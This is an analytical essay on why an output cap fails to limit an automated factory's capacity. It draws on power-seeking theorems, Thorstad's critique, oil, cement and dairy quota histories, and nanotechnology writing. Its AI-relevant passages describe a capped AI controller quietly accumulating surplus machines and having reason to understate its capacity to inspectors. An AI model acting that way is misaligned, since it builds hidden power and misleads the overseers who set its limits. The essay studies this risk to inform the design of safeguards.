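Which result applies depends on whether the cap is secure. When the controller can already meet a permanent cap, more machines cannot improve its deliveries. The first result then shows only that building does not harm its goal, so a controller with free materials may or may not build. If extra machines could raise the value of its deliveries, as they could after the cap lapsed, the second result applies and every best plan includes building. The second result extends to an agent that cares somewhat about the region, as long as its gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in the region.

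The same paper gives a toy example in which the world consists of bits set to 0 or 1, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit for energy and use the energy to change a 0 to a 1. If there are enough 0s in those regions, it destroys all the bits, or all but one, in the region it is indifferent to. If every bit it cared about were already a 1, it would have no use for more energy, and a controller under a permanent cap is in the same position.

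Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is close to omniscient, since it finds the best of all possible plans. Their model can't predict when a system with limited foresight would start to gather resources. Materials also complicate the case of the pump plant. Steel built into a machine is no longer available for other uses, so a new machine counts as a cheap lunch only if it eventually returns as much as went into it.

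The best-known theorems come from Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose paper *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021) asks what agents would do under a wide range of goals. Thorstad sets out a simplified version. An agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state is the average, over the rewards the agent might have, of what it could achieve from there if it acted perfectly:

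power of a state = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of (best total reward from that state − reward of the state itself)

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the multiplier keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. Under similar conditions, if two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, the one that leads to a wider choice of futures tends to be best.

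Suppose an agent can take one action that lets it choose among three permanent outcomes, or another that leads to a single permanent outcome. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. In 18 of them, one of the three outcomes has the highest reward, so the agent does better to take the action that gives it a choice.

A plant with 200 machines can do everything a plant with 100 can, by switching half of them off, and more. But turning steel into machines closes off other uses of the steel. The theorem covers only cases where one set of futures contains a copy of the other, so it does not show that most controllers would build. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

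### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad mainly objects that these arguments infer what an agent will do from what would help it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system may likewise have several values, each limiting what it will do for the sake of the others. This is a sound objection to predictions of catastrophe, which are right only if an agent wants power enough to disempower humanity for it.

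This objection has less force against the prediction that a capped controller will build surplus machines. Unlike a bank robber, a controller that adds machines under an output cap breaks no rule and harms nobody at the time. Even a weak motive could therefore be enough to make it build them, and so could a decent one, such as wanting to be ready if customers suddenly need more pumps.

Thorstad also objects to the counting of rewards. An agent acts on the values it has, and shuffled versions of those values are irrelevant to its behaviour unless it could easily have ended up with them instead. In his example, he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. Listing more crimes he could commit against her increases the number of shuffled versions of his values that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. The theorem doesn't model training, so it can't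 show which values a trained system is likely to acquire.

He replaces the single "shut down" state in one of Turner's examples with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. Either designers can remove the danger by adding a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that its states are all much alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide to behaviour. The pump plant example has a similar weakness. One could describe "leave the machines idle" as thousands of states, one for each arrangement of the machines, but this would not make idleness more attractive.

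His evidence about present systems is thinner. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise an appalling plan when someone described it, but a refusal in conversation is little evidence of whether a system running a factory for months would approve one more routine purchase of steel.

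Given these objections, the theorems are weak grounds for predicting what a particular controller will do. Thorstad, following work by J. Dmitri Gallow, concludes that such predictions need substantive assumptions about the agent and its situation. The designer of an output cap can often supply these by looking up the date of the next review, the rule for sharing quotas, the failure rate of the machines and the price of materials. The calculation for a lapsing cap needs only facts like these and a controller that, like most manufacturers, would deliver more pumps if the cap allowed it. A designer who also chooses the controller's objective may be able to remove this preference for more output, as discussed in "Building limits on growth into machines and controllers".

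## How oil, cement and milk producers built capacity under quotas

Oil states, Norwegian cement firms and Irish dairy farmers have all added capacity while a quota limited what they could sell. The oil states and cement firms could get larger quotas by adding capacity. The dairy farmers knew years ahead when their quota would end.

### The United Arab Emirates and its oil quota

OPEC+, made up of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and partners led by Russia, limits its members' crude oil production to support prices. It sets each member's quota by applying a cut to that member's baseline. If every member takes the same percentage cut, a member with a higher baseline gets a higher quota, as Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* explains. Members with growing capacity, such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Iraq, used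 that growth to argue for higher quotas, according to The New Arab's *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks*.

The UAE raised its oil production capacity by nearly 40 percent in six years, to 4.85 million barrels a day, according to The National's *No more quotas* (2026). Its quota was only 3.4 million, which left about 30 percent of that capacity unused. In February 2026, before war with Iran disrupted Gulf exports, it produced just over 3.4 million barrels a day, almost exactly its quota, so its production figures did not reveal the extra capacity.

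The extra capacity had already earned the UAE some extra quota. Its quota rose by 300,000 barrels a day in 2024 after it had long stressed how much capacity it kept idle, according to S&P Global's *UAE, OPEC's third-largest producer, charts new course outside bloc* (2026). But the increase was less than a quarter of the capacity it had added over the six years, and the UAE left both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026. Amena Bakr, an analyst at the data firm Kpler, told The National that the country had invested too much to want any capacity idle.

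Her explanation suggests that building capacity can itself make a cap less likely to last, because a producer with 1.4 million barrels a day of idle capacity has more to gain from leaving than one with none. The pump-plant calculations left out this danger because they treated the chance that a cap will lapse as fixed.

The war makes it hard to tell how much leaving OPEC changed the UAE's output. Production fell to just under 1.9 million barrels a day in March, while the country was still a member, because Iran had blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. By September it had reached 3.917 million, according to the outside estimates that OPEC compiles. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) calculates that this was 470,000 more than the quota that would have applied in May. The International Energy Agency expected 4.4 million for September. The UAE's state oil company, ADNOC,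 disputes the published data.

Within five months of leaving, the UAE had brought about a third of its previously idle capacity into use by the first estimate, or about two-thirds by the IEA's. Most Gulf producers still in OPEC+ pumped less than their quotas in September, so the UAE might well have produced more in peacetime. But the war also raised oil prices, which gave every producer that could still export a reason to pump more.

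The hope of a larger quota is only part of the reason for the UAE's build-up. When the UAE left OPEC, it said that it had invested to meet changing demand. Reuters' *ADNOC set to push shale-style oil, gas projects after UAE's OPEC exit* (2026) reports that ADNOC still aims for 5 million barrels a day of capacity by 2027, and that the energy minister has said 6 million is possible if markets require it. A country outside OPEC+ can't be building to win quota, so it must expect to sell the oil. The UAE may have built its earlier capacity for the same reason, if the government thought that the quota would eventually rise or that the country would leave.

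Other members' capacity shrank under the same system. The New Arab mentions declines among African members, and Angola left OPEC in 2024 in a dispute over its production target. A quota does not make a producer expand if its fields are running down or it can't raise the money.

### The 2026 audit of oil capacity

OPEC+ decided in 2025 to replace negotiated baselines with measured ones. Its new standard is maximum sustainable capacity, the average maximum number of barrels a day that a country can produce within 90 days and sustain for a year, including planned maintenance (Argus, *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines*, 2025). Analysts usually define spare capacity as production that a country can start within 30 days and sustain for at least 90. The OPEC+ standard allows more time to start but requires production to last much longer, so it excludes a short burst that would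 damage a field or postpone repairs.

The American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton assessed most members' capacity during 2026. Under the plan Argus describes, a firm from outside the United States would assess Russia and Venezuela, which were under sanctions. Iran's figure would be its average production from August to October 2026, which measures output instead of capacity, and the two could differ widely in wartime.

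Ministers endorsed the results on 29 November 2026 as the reference for 2027 baselines, as Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports. They postponed the decision on output levels until 6 June 2027, or earlier if the market allows. Some countries asked for more talks with the consultants, which are due to finish by the end of March. Khaleej Times' *Iraq in talks with Opec to raise oil quota to 5.9 million* (2026) says that Iraq "held up" the assessment at the same meeting. The two accounts could both be true if members accepted the audit in principle but some still disputed their own numbers. OPEC+ has not published the national results.

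Iraq objected that its assessed capacity of 4.92 million barrels a day was too low. It has asked for a quota of 5.9 million, and according to UA.News' *Iraq rejects OPEC+ assessment of its production capacity* it wants OPEC+ to recognise a capacity of about 6 million. The same report gives the IEA's estimate as 4.87 million, close to the consultants' figure. It also says Iraq reported producing 4.888 million barrels a day in October, while OPEC's outside sources estimated 4.491 million. Kazakhstan also objected that its assessment was too low, according to The Straits Times' *OPEC+ set to keep oil output unchanged as Iran war, capacity rifts* (2026).

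Their objections make sense once baselines depend on capacity. If OPEC+ set every quota at 90 percent of the baseline, Iraq would get a quota of about 4.43 million barrels a day with an assessed capacity of 4.92 million, and 5.4 million with an assessed capacity of 6 million. The higher assessment would add nearly a million barrels a day to Iraq's quota without any new wells. Iraq could gain the same amount by building the capacity, and members can ask for a new assessment every year.

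Under negotiated baselines, a country that added 100,000 barrels a day of capacity could not count on any extra quota. If quotas were instead set at 90 percent of measured capacity, it would receive an extra 90,000 barrels a day. To keep total production unchanged, the group would then have to lower the percentage for everyone. The other members would lose quota, which would give them the same reason to build capacity as the two pump plants that shared a cap.

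The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, presented this incentive as an advantage. "The process rewards those who invest in their upstream," he said, meaning exploration and production. According to Argus, the assessments will also take planned drilling and new projects into account. This is reasonable for a group that manages a market, because quotas that match what countries can produce are more credible and the world may need the spare capacity in a crisis. But if the aim is to prevent a surge in output, rewarding members for the capacity to exceed their quotas is a serious defect.

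No one yet knows how much capacity producers will build because of the audit. It measured existing capacity, and the war has disrupted expansion projects across the Middle East, according to The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady ahead of tougher call* (2026).

German coal producers tried a similar system after 1919. According to a 1932 account quoted by Steen and Sørgard, technical experts periodically assessed the capacity of each firm in a legal cartel. The cartel then set each firm's production, and its votes in the general assembly, as a percentage of that capacity. The firms expanded to increase their shares until capacity was around 25 percent above their peak production during the boom. Expert assessment did not prevent this expansion, because firms could still raise their assessed capacity by building more.

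### Norwegian cement after 1955

Cartels rarely leave good records because they are usually illegal, but Norway's cement cartel was legal. *On the Workings of a Cartel* (Röller and Steen 2005; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006) uses the cartel's prices, production and exports from 1955 to 1968 to test whether dividing a market according to firms' capacity leads them to overbuild.

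The firms sold their cement in Norway through a common sales office. The office decided how much to sell at home and gave each firm a share in proportion to its capacity, but it did not limit capacity. The firms exported whatever they could not sell at home. They ran their kilns at full capacity and could store very little cement, so production is a good measure of capacity.

From 1955 to 1968, Norwegian production rose by 150 percent, while consumption rose by only 50 percent. Exports reached 828,000 tonnes in 1968, more than 40 percent of that year's production and about as much as the country had produced in 1955.

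Röller and Steen's explanation starts with what a firm gains from the capacity to make one more tonne. It can export the tonne at the world price. Its share of Norwegian capacity also rises, so it may sell slightly more at home, where the price is higher. The extra home quota is

(1 − the firm's share of capacity) × (home sales ÷ total production)

Suppose three equal firms sell 60 percent of their cement at home. One more tonne of capacity gives a firm another 0.4 tonnes of home quota. If cement sells for 300 kroner at home and 200 abroad, that quota is worth 40 kroner, and the firm earns 240 kroner from the extra tonne. It will therefore build the capacity even if the tonne costs 230 kroner to make. Together, the three firms gain only the export price of 200 kroner, since total home sales have not changed, and the other 40 kroner come from the two firms that lose quota.

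Röller and Steen assumed that each firm made this calculation and built capacity until another tonne would have cost as much as it earned. They inferred the cost of a tonne, including the kiln, from the prices and quantities. They then estimated home demand from data up to 1982 and calculated what the firms would have earned under a single owner or in open competition.

They checked the inferred cost in two ways. First, it was above the world price every year, so the firms were exporting at a loss. This check is weak, because the formula gives that result whenever the home price is above the world price. The second, more informative check compared the inferred cost with accounting data on wages, fuel and materials, and found a correlation of 0.96. Both series were falling, which inflates that figure, but the correlation between their year-to-year changes was still 0.59.

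In the model, a single owner would have exported nothing, because each tonne cost more to make than it earned abroad. It would also have sold somewhat less at home to raise the price. On this reckoning, the capacity behind all 828,000 tonnes of exports in 1968, and a little more, was surplus. Röller and Steen estimate that a single owner would have earned 48 million kroner more that year than the cartel did. But the cartel still earned 107 million more than the firms would have earned by competing, so it was worth keeping despite the waste. (In the model by Fershtman and Gandal described earlier, by contrast, firms would do better to compete.)

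Overly high demand forecasts do not seem to explain why the firms overbuilt. In 1957 the largest producer forecast that Norway would consume 1.35 million tonnes of cement in 1967, and actual consumption was 1.358 million. Röller and Steen also consider whether the firms built to deter foreign competitors, but reject this because cement producers elsewhere in Europe had the same motive and expanded much later. That argument is less convincing than the forecast evidence, since producers in other countries may have faced different threats.

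Kilns also became much larger. An efficient kiln produced 150,000 tonnes a year after the Second World War, while the largest installed in 1966 and 1967 produced 500,000, more than a third of Norwegian consumption. A firm that only wanted a modern kiln might have got more capacity than it needed. Röller and Steen say that producers phased out old kilns gradually, which kept the overall improvement fairly smooth, but kiln size could still explain some of the exports in the last few years.

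The cartel's earlier history gives mixed support to the explanation that its sharing rule led firms to overbuild. After the war, Norway rationed imports of equipment, so firms needed government permission to expand until the mid-1950s. The overbuilding began once this restriction ended. The rationing was not meant to restrain the cartel, but it limited capacity while the sharing rule already encouraged firms to build. In the 1930s, however, the cartel faced no such restriction, yet exports fell from more than half of production to about a tenth. The firms had entered the cartel with nearly twice the capacity that Norway needed, so they had little reason to add more. *Semicollusion in the Norwegian Cement Market*, by Steen and Sørgard, covers 1927 to 1982 and also finds that the sharing rule best explains the later expansion. It is not fully independent confirmation, since Steen worked on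 both studies and they examine the same cartel.

Steen and Sørgard report that when the producers renegotiated their agreement in the early 1960s, they complained about the lack of coordination over capacity, but they did not agree on a limit. They merged in 1968, as the agreement was running out, and the new company closed the excess capacity during the 1970s.

Unlike a full output cap, this cartel's quotas covered only sales in Norway, and exports paid for much of the cost of the extra kilns. If the quotas had covered exports too, surplus kilns would have stood idle and earned nothing directly, and the firms would probably have built fewer of them.

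### Irish milk before and after 2015

From 1984 to 31 March 2015, the European Union limited how much milk farmers could deliver and charged a levy on the excess. Governments settled the end date in 2008 and raised national quotas by 1 percent a year for five years to ease the change. Unlike the oil states and the cement firms, farmers could not win a larger quota by adding capacity, so keeping more cows could only prepare them for the quota's end.

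Ireland had about 1.09 million dairy cows in 2007 and 1.07 million in 2010, according to official June survey figures published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas 2018). The herd then grew every year under the quota, reaching 1.226 million in 2014, 14 percent more than in 2010. The table also includes milk deliveries from the national statistics office (CSO, *Dairy Farming*), and its last column shows deliveries per cow.

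| | Dairy cows in June (thousands) | Milk delivered (million litres) | Litres per cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,163 | 5,423 | 4,660 |
| 2014 | 1,226 | 5,649 | 4,610 |
| 2015 | 1,296 | 6,395 | 4,940 |
| 2016 | 1,398 | 6,654 | 4,760 |
| 2017 | 1,433 | 7,263 | 5,070 |
| 2018 | 1,481 | 7,585 | 5,120 |

In 2014, the last full year of quotas, the herd grew by 5.4 percent and deliveries by 4.2 percent. In 2015 the herd grew by 5.7 percent and deliveries by 13.2 percent, even though the quota still applied for the first three months. More than half of the extra milk therefore came from a higher yield per cow. Better weather or feed may have helped, and the yield fell back in 2016. But yield would also be expected to rise suddenly if farmers had been holding back production to avoid the levy.

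The herd figures also understate how much farmers had prepared. By June 2016 the herd was 31 percent larger than in 2010. A heifer gives no milk until she has her first calf, usually at about two years old, so nearly all the young cows that had joined the herd by then were born while the quota was in force. A count of milking cows in 2014 would have missed these heifers, just as a count of working machines in the pump plant would miss machines two weeks from completion.

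A count of all cattle would have shown even less of the growth in dairy capacity. In the year to June 2015, Ireland gained 69,000 dairy cows and lost 53,000 other cows, mostly kept for beef, while total cattle numbers rose by only 0.5 percent. Farmers seem to have moved land and feed from beef to milk as well as adding cows.

The growth may have had other causes besides the end of the quota. The 1 percent annual increases gave farmers some room to expand before 2015, but they added up to only about 5 percent, much less than the herd grew. High milk prices can't explain the jump in 2015, because Agriland reported that year that falling prices had not slowed production. Local conditions clearly mattered. Quotas ended across the European Union at the same time, but milk production rose by 54 percent in Ireland from 2010 to 2018 and only 16 percent in the Union as a whole, according to eDairy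 News.

Ireland still had about 328,000 more dairy cows in June 2024 than in June 2015, for a total of 1.624 million, although Teagasc (2024), the national agricultural research body, notes that numbers had begun to level off.

### From human producers to automated controllers

In all three cases, producers expanded under a quota when they expected to profit from the extra capacity, and they didn't need to break the rules to do it. They expanded even when they had to pay heavily for it and, in the cement cartel, even when it made the group poorer. But these are cases where producers did expand. Other capped producers may not, since some oil producers shrank and some dairy countries grew more slowly.

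The producers also expanded slowly. The next table converts their growth into doubling times.

| | Growth under the quota | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| UAE oil capacity, six years to 2026 | nearly 40% | about 12 years |
| Norwegian cement production, 1955 to 1968 | 150% | about 10 years |
| Irish dairy herd, 2010 to 2014 | 14% | about 20 years |

The UAE's oil production capacity grew by about 6 percent a year, so an official who inspected the fields annually could have spent a year arguing about the increase without much harm. Binder estimates a doubling time of about one year for a fully automated economy. At that rate, capacity would double during the same delay.

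Cost also held human producers back. The UAE had to finance its wells, and the Norwegian firms lost money on their exports until they merged. A controller that builds with idle machines, as in the pump plant, pays only for materials. It also needs fewer lenders, contractors and workers, any of whom might refuse to help or might tell someone what it is building.

Outsiders will probably also learn less about an automated factory's capacity than they did about oil or dairy capacity. The UAE and Iraq publicised their capacity because it supported their claims to a larger quota, and Irish farmers had little reason to hide the size of their herds. If a cap is meant to prevent a surge in output, reporting a large capacity could lead to tighter restrictions, so whoever controls the factory has more reason to understate its capacity than to advertise it.

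An automated controller might also be more restrained than any of these producers. All of them wanted to sell more than their quotas allowed, so these cases contain no evidence about how a controller designed without that preference would behave.

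## The arguments for and against a separate limit on capacity

The producers in those quota regimes did not run factories that could build more factories. Writers have discussed such self-replicating factories since at least the 1970s, mostly in connection with nanotechnology. They mainly feared that machines would copy themselves out of control or that someone would use them to mass-produce weapons. They seldom discussed quotas, so applying their arguments to an output cap requires an inference they did not make.

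### Runaway machines and mass production

In *The World, The Flesh and the Devil*, a 1972 lecture at Birkbeck College in London, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a single "egg machine" that could grow into a whole industry. With the right program, he said, the egg and its descendants could build cities and power stations, launch spaceships or raise chickens, on any scale. He thought unwise use could quickly lead to ecological disaster, so people might strictly limit such machines on Earth and let them multiply on the Moon, on Mars and among the asteroids instead.

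Dyson assumed that humans would always control the programs, and he did not say what would restrain the machines if humans lost that control. An output cap would be a poor safeguard, because an egg machine, like Hall's molecular robots, could multiply without delivering anything. This is an inference from Dyson's lecture, in which he considered where people would use the machines and proposed no quota.

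In Philip K. Dick's story *Autofac*, each factory keeps to its own area, but the network has no limit. The network will shut down only when its production merely duplicates what outsiders make. This rule fails because the network controls all the equipment for making milk, so the survivors of the war can't make any themselves. They trick two factories into fighting over tungsten, and the network stops delivering consumer goods and starts making weapons. Later, a wrecked factory fires out capsules of tiny machines that begin building replicas of it. The sudden switch from food to weapons is the kind of surge that a capacity cap would make smaller, although the story is not evidence about real factories.

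By the early 2000s, some nanotechnologists were arguing that accidental runaway copying, often called grey goo, was avoidable. According to a list reprinted by Freitas and Merkle, a runaway machine would have to move through the environment, protect itself, carry its own blueprints, digest whatever it found and build copies. A machine fixed inside a factory needs only the ability to build.

Freitas and Merkle also quote a 2004 paper in which Chris Phoenix and the engineer Eric Drexler say that governments can and should ban dangerous self-replicating machines, because nobody needs them. A nanofactory, which would build goods from molecules, could expand production quickly and cheaply without being able to move, live off natural resources or evolve. Phoenix and Drexler use "autoproductive" for manufacturing systems that can make more of their own kind but are not autonomous self-replicators.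 They consider weapons a greater danger than runaway machines, because weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment.

An autoproductive factory can thus be safe from runaway copying and still expand its capacity enormously in a short time. The machines in the pump plant can't leave the building or gather raw materials from the land around it, but the spare ones will double in number every few months if the controller sets them to build more machines.

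Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) comes closest to an argument about latent capacity. Countries with self-replicating factories could multiply their arsenals at little cost, so a country that did not would be deliberately holding back. Gubrud thought a huge gap between what countries could produce and what they did produce was very unlikely to last. Rivals would also feel pressure to start building first.

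The value of a head start depends on how fast capacity grows. If two equal rivals each double their capacity once a year, the one that starts a month early stays about 6 percent ahead. If they double it every month, that lead is 100 percent. However, Gubrud's claim that the gap would close is a forecast about hostile states. A factory owner with no rival would not face the same pressure.

### Controlling what factories make

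Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, propose controlling factories and their products separately. Their nanofactory would be about the size of a microwave oven, with its molecular tools fastened inside. It would need permission from a central controller for each item and would build only approved designs. ("Building limits on growth into machines and controllers" covers such safeguards.)

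Phoenix and Treder would approve the factory itself for unlimited copying, so their proposal does not limit capacity, even though they consider the factories far more dangerous than most of their products. They reason that if no copy can build unapproved designs, each new one is as safe as the first. They also fear that too much restriction would encourage black markets and secret development.

Their reasoning holds only while the controls work. If a flaw let each factory make one forbidden item a day, the number of forbidden items made each day would equal the number of factories, whether that was ten or ten million. That number could grow quickly. Phoenix and Treder cite an estimate that a tabletop factory could duplicate itself in an hour, and at that rate one factory could become nearly 17 million in a day if materials allowed.

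Phoenix and Treder expect the controls to be "virtually unbreakable" and would disable faulty models remotely. That would help once someone had discovered the flaw, but a limit on the number of factories would reduce the damage before then. The limit would also be easy to add to their system, because every request to copy a factory already goes through the central controller.

Freitas and Merkle likewise prefer to regulate by kind. They point out that anyone can buy a highway flare, but only military specialists have legal access to high-yield plastic explosives. They would ban the most dangerous kinds of nanomanufacturing system and allow safer kinds under supervision. The Foresight guidelines, which they helped to draft, come closer to limiting amounts by recommending designs that limit proliferation and make replicating systems traceable, but they set no numerical limit. Regulation by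 kind suits machines that are dangerous individually, but a pump machine becomes a concern only in large numbers.

### The premises of a capacity cap

The argument for a capacity cap combines these writers' claims about fast, cheap capacity with the fact that an output cap does not limit machinery. It has six premises:

1. An output cap allows the controller to add machines.
2. The controller can add them quickly and cheaply.
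3. The controller may have reason to add them while it obeys the cap.
4. The cap may end or fail, and the machines could then make the capped good faster than outsiders could respond.
5. The extra goods would do serious harm.
6. A limit on machines would prevent more harm than it caused.

If all six are true, anyone who relies on an output cap for protection should limit capacity too.

An output cap that covers only the finished product, as the quotas on oil, cement and milk did, allows a plant to add machines. A cap on everything the plant makes, including machines for its own use, would prevent much of this expansion, although the controller could still buy machines.

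Fast, cheap growth is plausible for automated factories but far from certain. Freitas and Merkle quote an argument that chip plants keep getting more expensive because they can't make their own equipment, while machines that could build themselves would cost no more than their products. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of settlements in space, sets out what the growth of such a system depends on:

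growth rate = share of new plant reinvested × new plant made per unit of existing plant − rate of retirement

In the pump plant, each machine assigned to building more machines adds a fifth of a machine a month. If the controller assigned only half the new machines to this work, and 2 percent of the machines doing it wore out each month, their number would grow by 8 percent a month and double every nine months instead of every 3.8.

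The formula counts only plant that is compatible and ready to work, because surplus steel can't replace a missing motor or chip. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* predicts that robots will install towers and tanks well before they can make the active components. If every new pump machine needed a bought-in motor, a supplier delivering 20 motors a month would limit the plant to 20 new machines a month, however many existing machines were building them.

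Growth can also level off. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes a robot population that keeps amplifying itself from one that sustains itself but reaches a ceiling. Robots may do most of the work of making robots in both cases, so an inspector who finds a plant building its own machines can't assume that the number of machines will keep doubling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts a gradual start, because humans would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots.

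The quota histories support the claim that a producer may add capacity while obeying a cap, at least if it wants to sell more. They also show that caps end, as the European milk quota did on schedule and the UAE's oil quota did when the country left OPEC+. Whether outsiders could respond in time depends on how quickly a plant can change what it makes, so machines that can switch products in a day are a much greater concern than machines that need a year of retooling.

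The harm varies even more. When Irish farmers expanded, the main result was more milk. But IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* warns that any country with unrestricted molecular manufacturing could cheaply stockpile huge numbers of powerful weapons. The argument for a separate limit on capacity is therefore strong for a few dangerous goods and weak for most of what factories make.

Nuclear arms control provides a parallel. In *Lecture at the Mitchell Institute*, Sokolski worries that China could use its existing and planned uranium enrichment and plutonium recycling plants to make many hundreds more weapons. The lecture's introduction calls for American arms control to give more prominence to limiting such a build-up, alongside attention to the number of warheads. A limit on warheads covers a stock of finished goods instead of monthly output, but like a limit on output, it leaves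 out the plants that could produce more.

### An output cap that could never fail

A capacity cap would be unnecessary if nobody could ever lift or break the output cap, because a thousand idle machines would then be as harmless as a hundred. But the output cap would have to remain secure for as long as the machines existed. An output cap with a 1 percent chance of failing each year has a 26 percent chance of failing at some point in 30 years.

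The amount of machinery determines how bad a failure would be. In a three-month surge, the pump plant would make 26,700 excess pumps with 990 machines, but 3,000 with 200 machines. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* advises assuming that someone will eventually escape regulation and arms control and use molecular manufacturing to make new weapons.

People can break capacity caps too, but a controller must first build the machines for a large surge in output, and that takes time. If the plant had a limit of 200 machines, an inspector who found 220 after a month could object before the plant had made any excess pumps.

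A capacity cap could also encourage producers to build machines in secret. Freitas and Merkle make a similar argument against banning molecular nanotechnology research. They say a ban would fail to stop everyone and would hold back responsible groups working on defences. The argument is weaker against a cap that leaves producers enough machines for their permitted output, because they would lose less by complying. It still applies to a controller that wants to raise output suddenly, so without effective inspection a capacity cap could mainly restrict the producers who obey it.

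### Spare capacity as insurance

Spare machines can be valuable in an emergency. *Reindustrialization and Great Power Competition*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls on the American government to test how quickly industry could produce weapons and repair damaged systems in a war, and how many suppliers could absorb shocks. A pump factory that always ran at full capacity would have trouble supplying extra pumps during a flood.

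Spare capacity may help countries agree to have fewer weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* describes the idea that a country can reduce its nuclear arsenal because it trusts its ability to build more weapons if a grave threat emerges. Countries would also have less reason to cheat because others could build more weapons too. Several American administrations endorsed this approach. A strict capacity cap could therefore make countries less willing to accept low limits on the weapons themselves.

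Rivals may see the same capacity as a threat. According to the Arms Control Association's *A Breakdown of Breakout*, some American policymakers and experts feared that Russia could use its large warhead production complex to offset arms reductions. Much of the complex's work was routine rebuilding, because Russian warheads lasted only 10 to 15 years. Maintaining an arsenal of 3,000 such warheads would require 200 to 300 new ones a year. A capacity cap below that level would eventually shrink the arsenal, even if the two sides had not agreed to reduce it.

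A stockpile can provide some of the same insurance with less risk, because it eventually runs out. If an emergency required an extra 1,000 pumps a month, a stockpile of 3,000 would last three months. Stockpiles are less useful for goods that spoil or for emergencies that require something nobody thought to store, so some spare capacity may be worth the risk. "Setting the capacity limit to match the output limit" considers how much to allow.

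### Machines with many uses

Limiting a plant's capacity to make one product is hard when the same general-purpose machines make other products. Suppose the pump plant also makes 5,000 valves a month, and a valve takes as much machine time as a pump. The plant needs 600 machines to make the valves and its 1,000 pumps, and those machines could make 6,000 pumps a month if it stopped making valves. Limiting the plant to 200 machines would reduce its potential pump output to 2,000 a month, but if it kept making 1,000 pumps, it could make only 1,000 valves.

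In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe describe a similar dilemma in arms control. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states want to restrain military competition without giving up the civilian benefits. States have still agreed to controls on nuclear reactors, rockets, aircraft and naval vessels, all of which have civilian counterparts.

A capacity cap can sometimes limit something that only the capped product needs. If the plant had pump tooling for only 120 machines, it could make no more than 1,200 pumps a month, and the other machines could keep making valves. But general-purpose machines may be able to make more tooling, so the inspector would have to monitor tooling production as well. If the machines could make the extra tooling in a day, the tooling limit would give outsiders very little time to respond.

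Missing deliveries can also warn outsiders that a plant has switched its machines to another use. In *Autofac*, the survivors receive a notice suspending all shipments when the factories prepare for war. If the pump plant switched its valve machines to pumps, its valve customers would soon notice that deliveries had stopped. Outsiders would get no such warning if, before the switch, the machines had been making more machines for the plant's own use.

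### Self-replication as a measure of risk

Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that a machine's ability to copy itself is a poor measure of its danger, which would be a reason against limiting only machines that can do so. The paper compares two nanofactories. The full factory turns chemicals such as acetylene into tiny blocks and assembles the blocks into products. The simple assembler starts with ready-made blocks and does perhaps a tenth as much.

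Engineers could design a self-copying version of the simple assembler more easily than one of the full factory, because they could make it entirely from blocks. The full factory would need about a hundred times as much machinery to make all its own parts. Both can make the same range of products, and the full factory can make a simple assembler, but neither can make a full factory. Yet a government trying to develop nanotechnology would gain more from obtaining the full factory.

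The example is a good reason not to treat self-copying machines as dangerous and all others as safe. It is a weaker objection to a capacity cap, which limits what the whole system can produce. Suppose one full factory makes enough blocks for ten products a day. Even with ten thousand simple assemblers, the system can make only ten products a day unless it gets more blocks. A second full factory would raise the limit to twenty.

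If blocks were stored, the number of assemblers would determine how quickly they could be turned into products. Suppose the controller had saved enough blocks for 50,000 products, and each assembler could make one product a day. Ten thousand assemblers would use up the store in five days, while ten would take more than 13 years.

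## Deciding what counts as productive capacity

The pump plant's capacity was easy to calculate because its 200 machines were identical, finished and working. A real plant may also have broken machines, half-built machines, and machines that could make pumps after some retooling. Most machines can also run harder than normal for a few months. A controller under a capacity cap will prefer a definition that leaves out as much of this extra capacity as possible.

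Anyone designing a cap on productive capacity has to decide how hard to assume the machines run, what unit to count in, which equipment to include, and whether to count everything or only the item that takes longest to obtain.

### How hard the machines run

In *Production Functions and the Concept of Capacity* (1968), the Norwegian economist Leif Johansen defined capacity as the most that existing plant and equipment can produce in a period if nothing restricts the supply of variable inputs, such as labour, materials and power. This widely used definition suits a capacity cap because a controller can order more materials much faster than it can build a factory. It also prevents a controller from lowering its measured capacity by emptying its storeroom before an inspection.

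Johansen's definition leaves open how many hours a day the machines run and how much maintenance their operators can skip. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Instructions for the Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* (2005) give manufacturers two sets of assumptions, one for normal conditions and one for an emergency such as a military mobilization. Under both, labour, materials and utilities are fully available.

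| | Full production capability | National emergency production |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | In place and ready to operate | All in place, including those that need extensive reconditioning |
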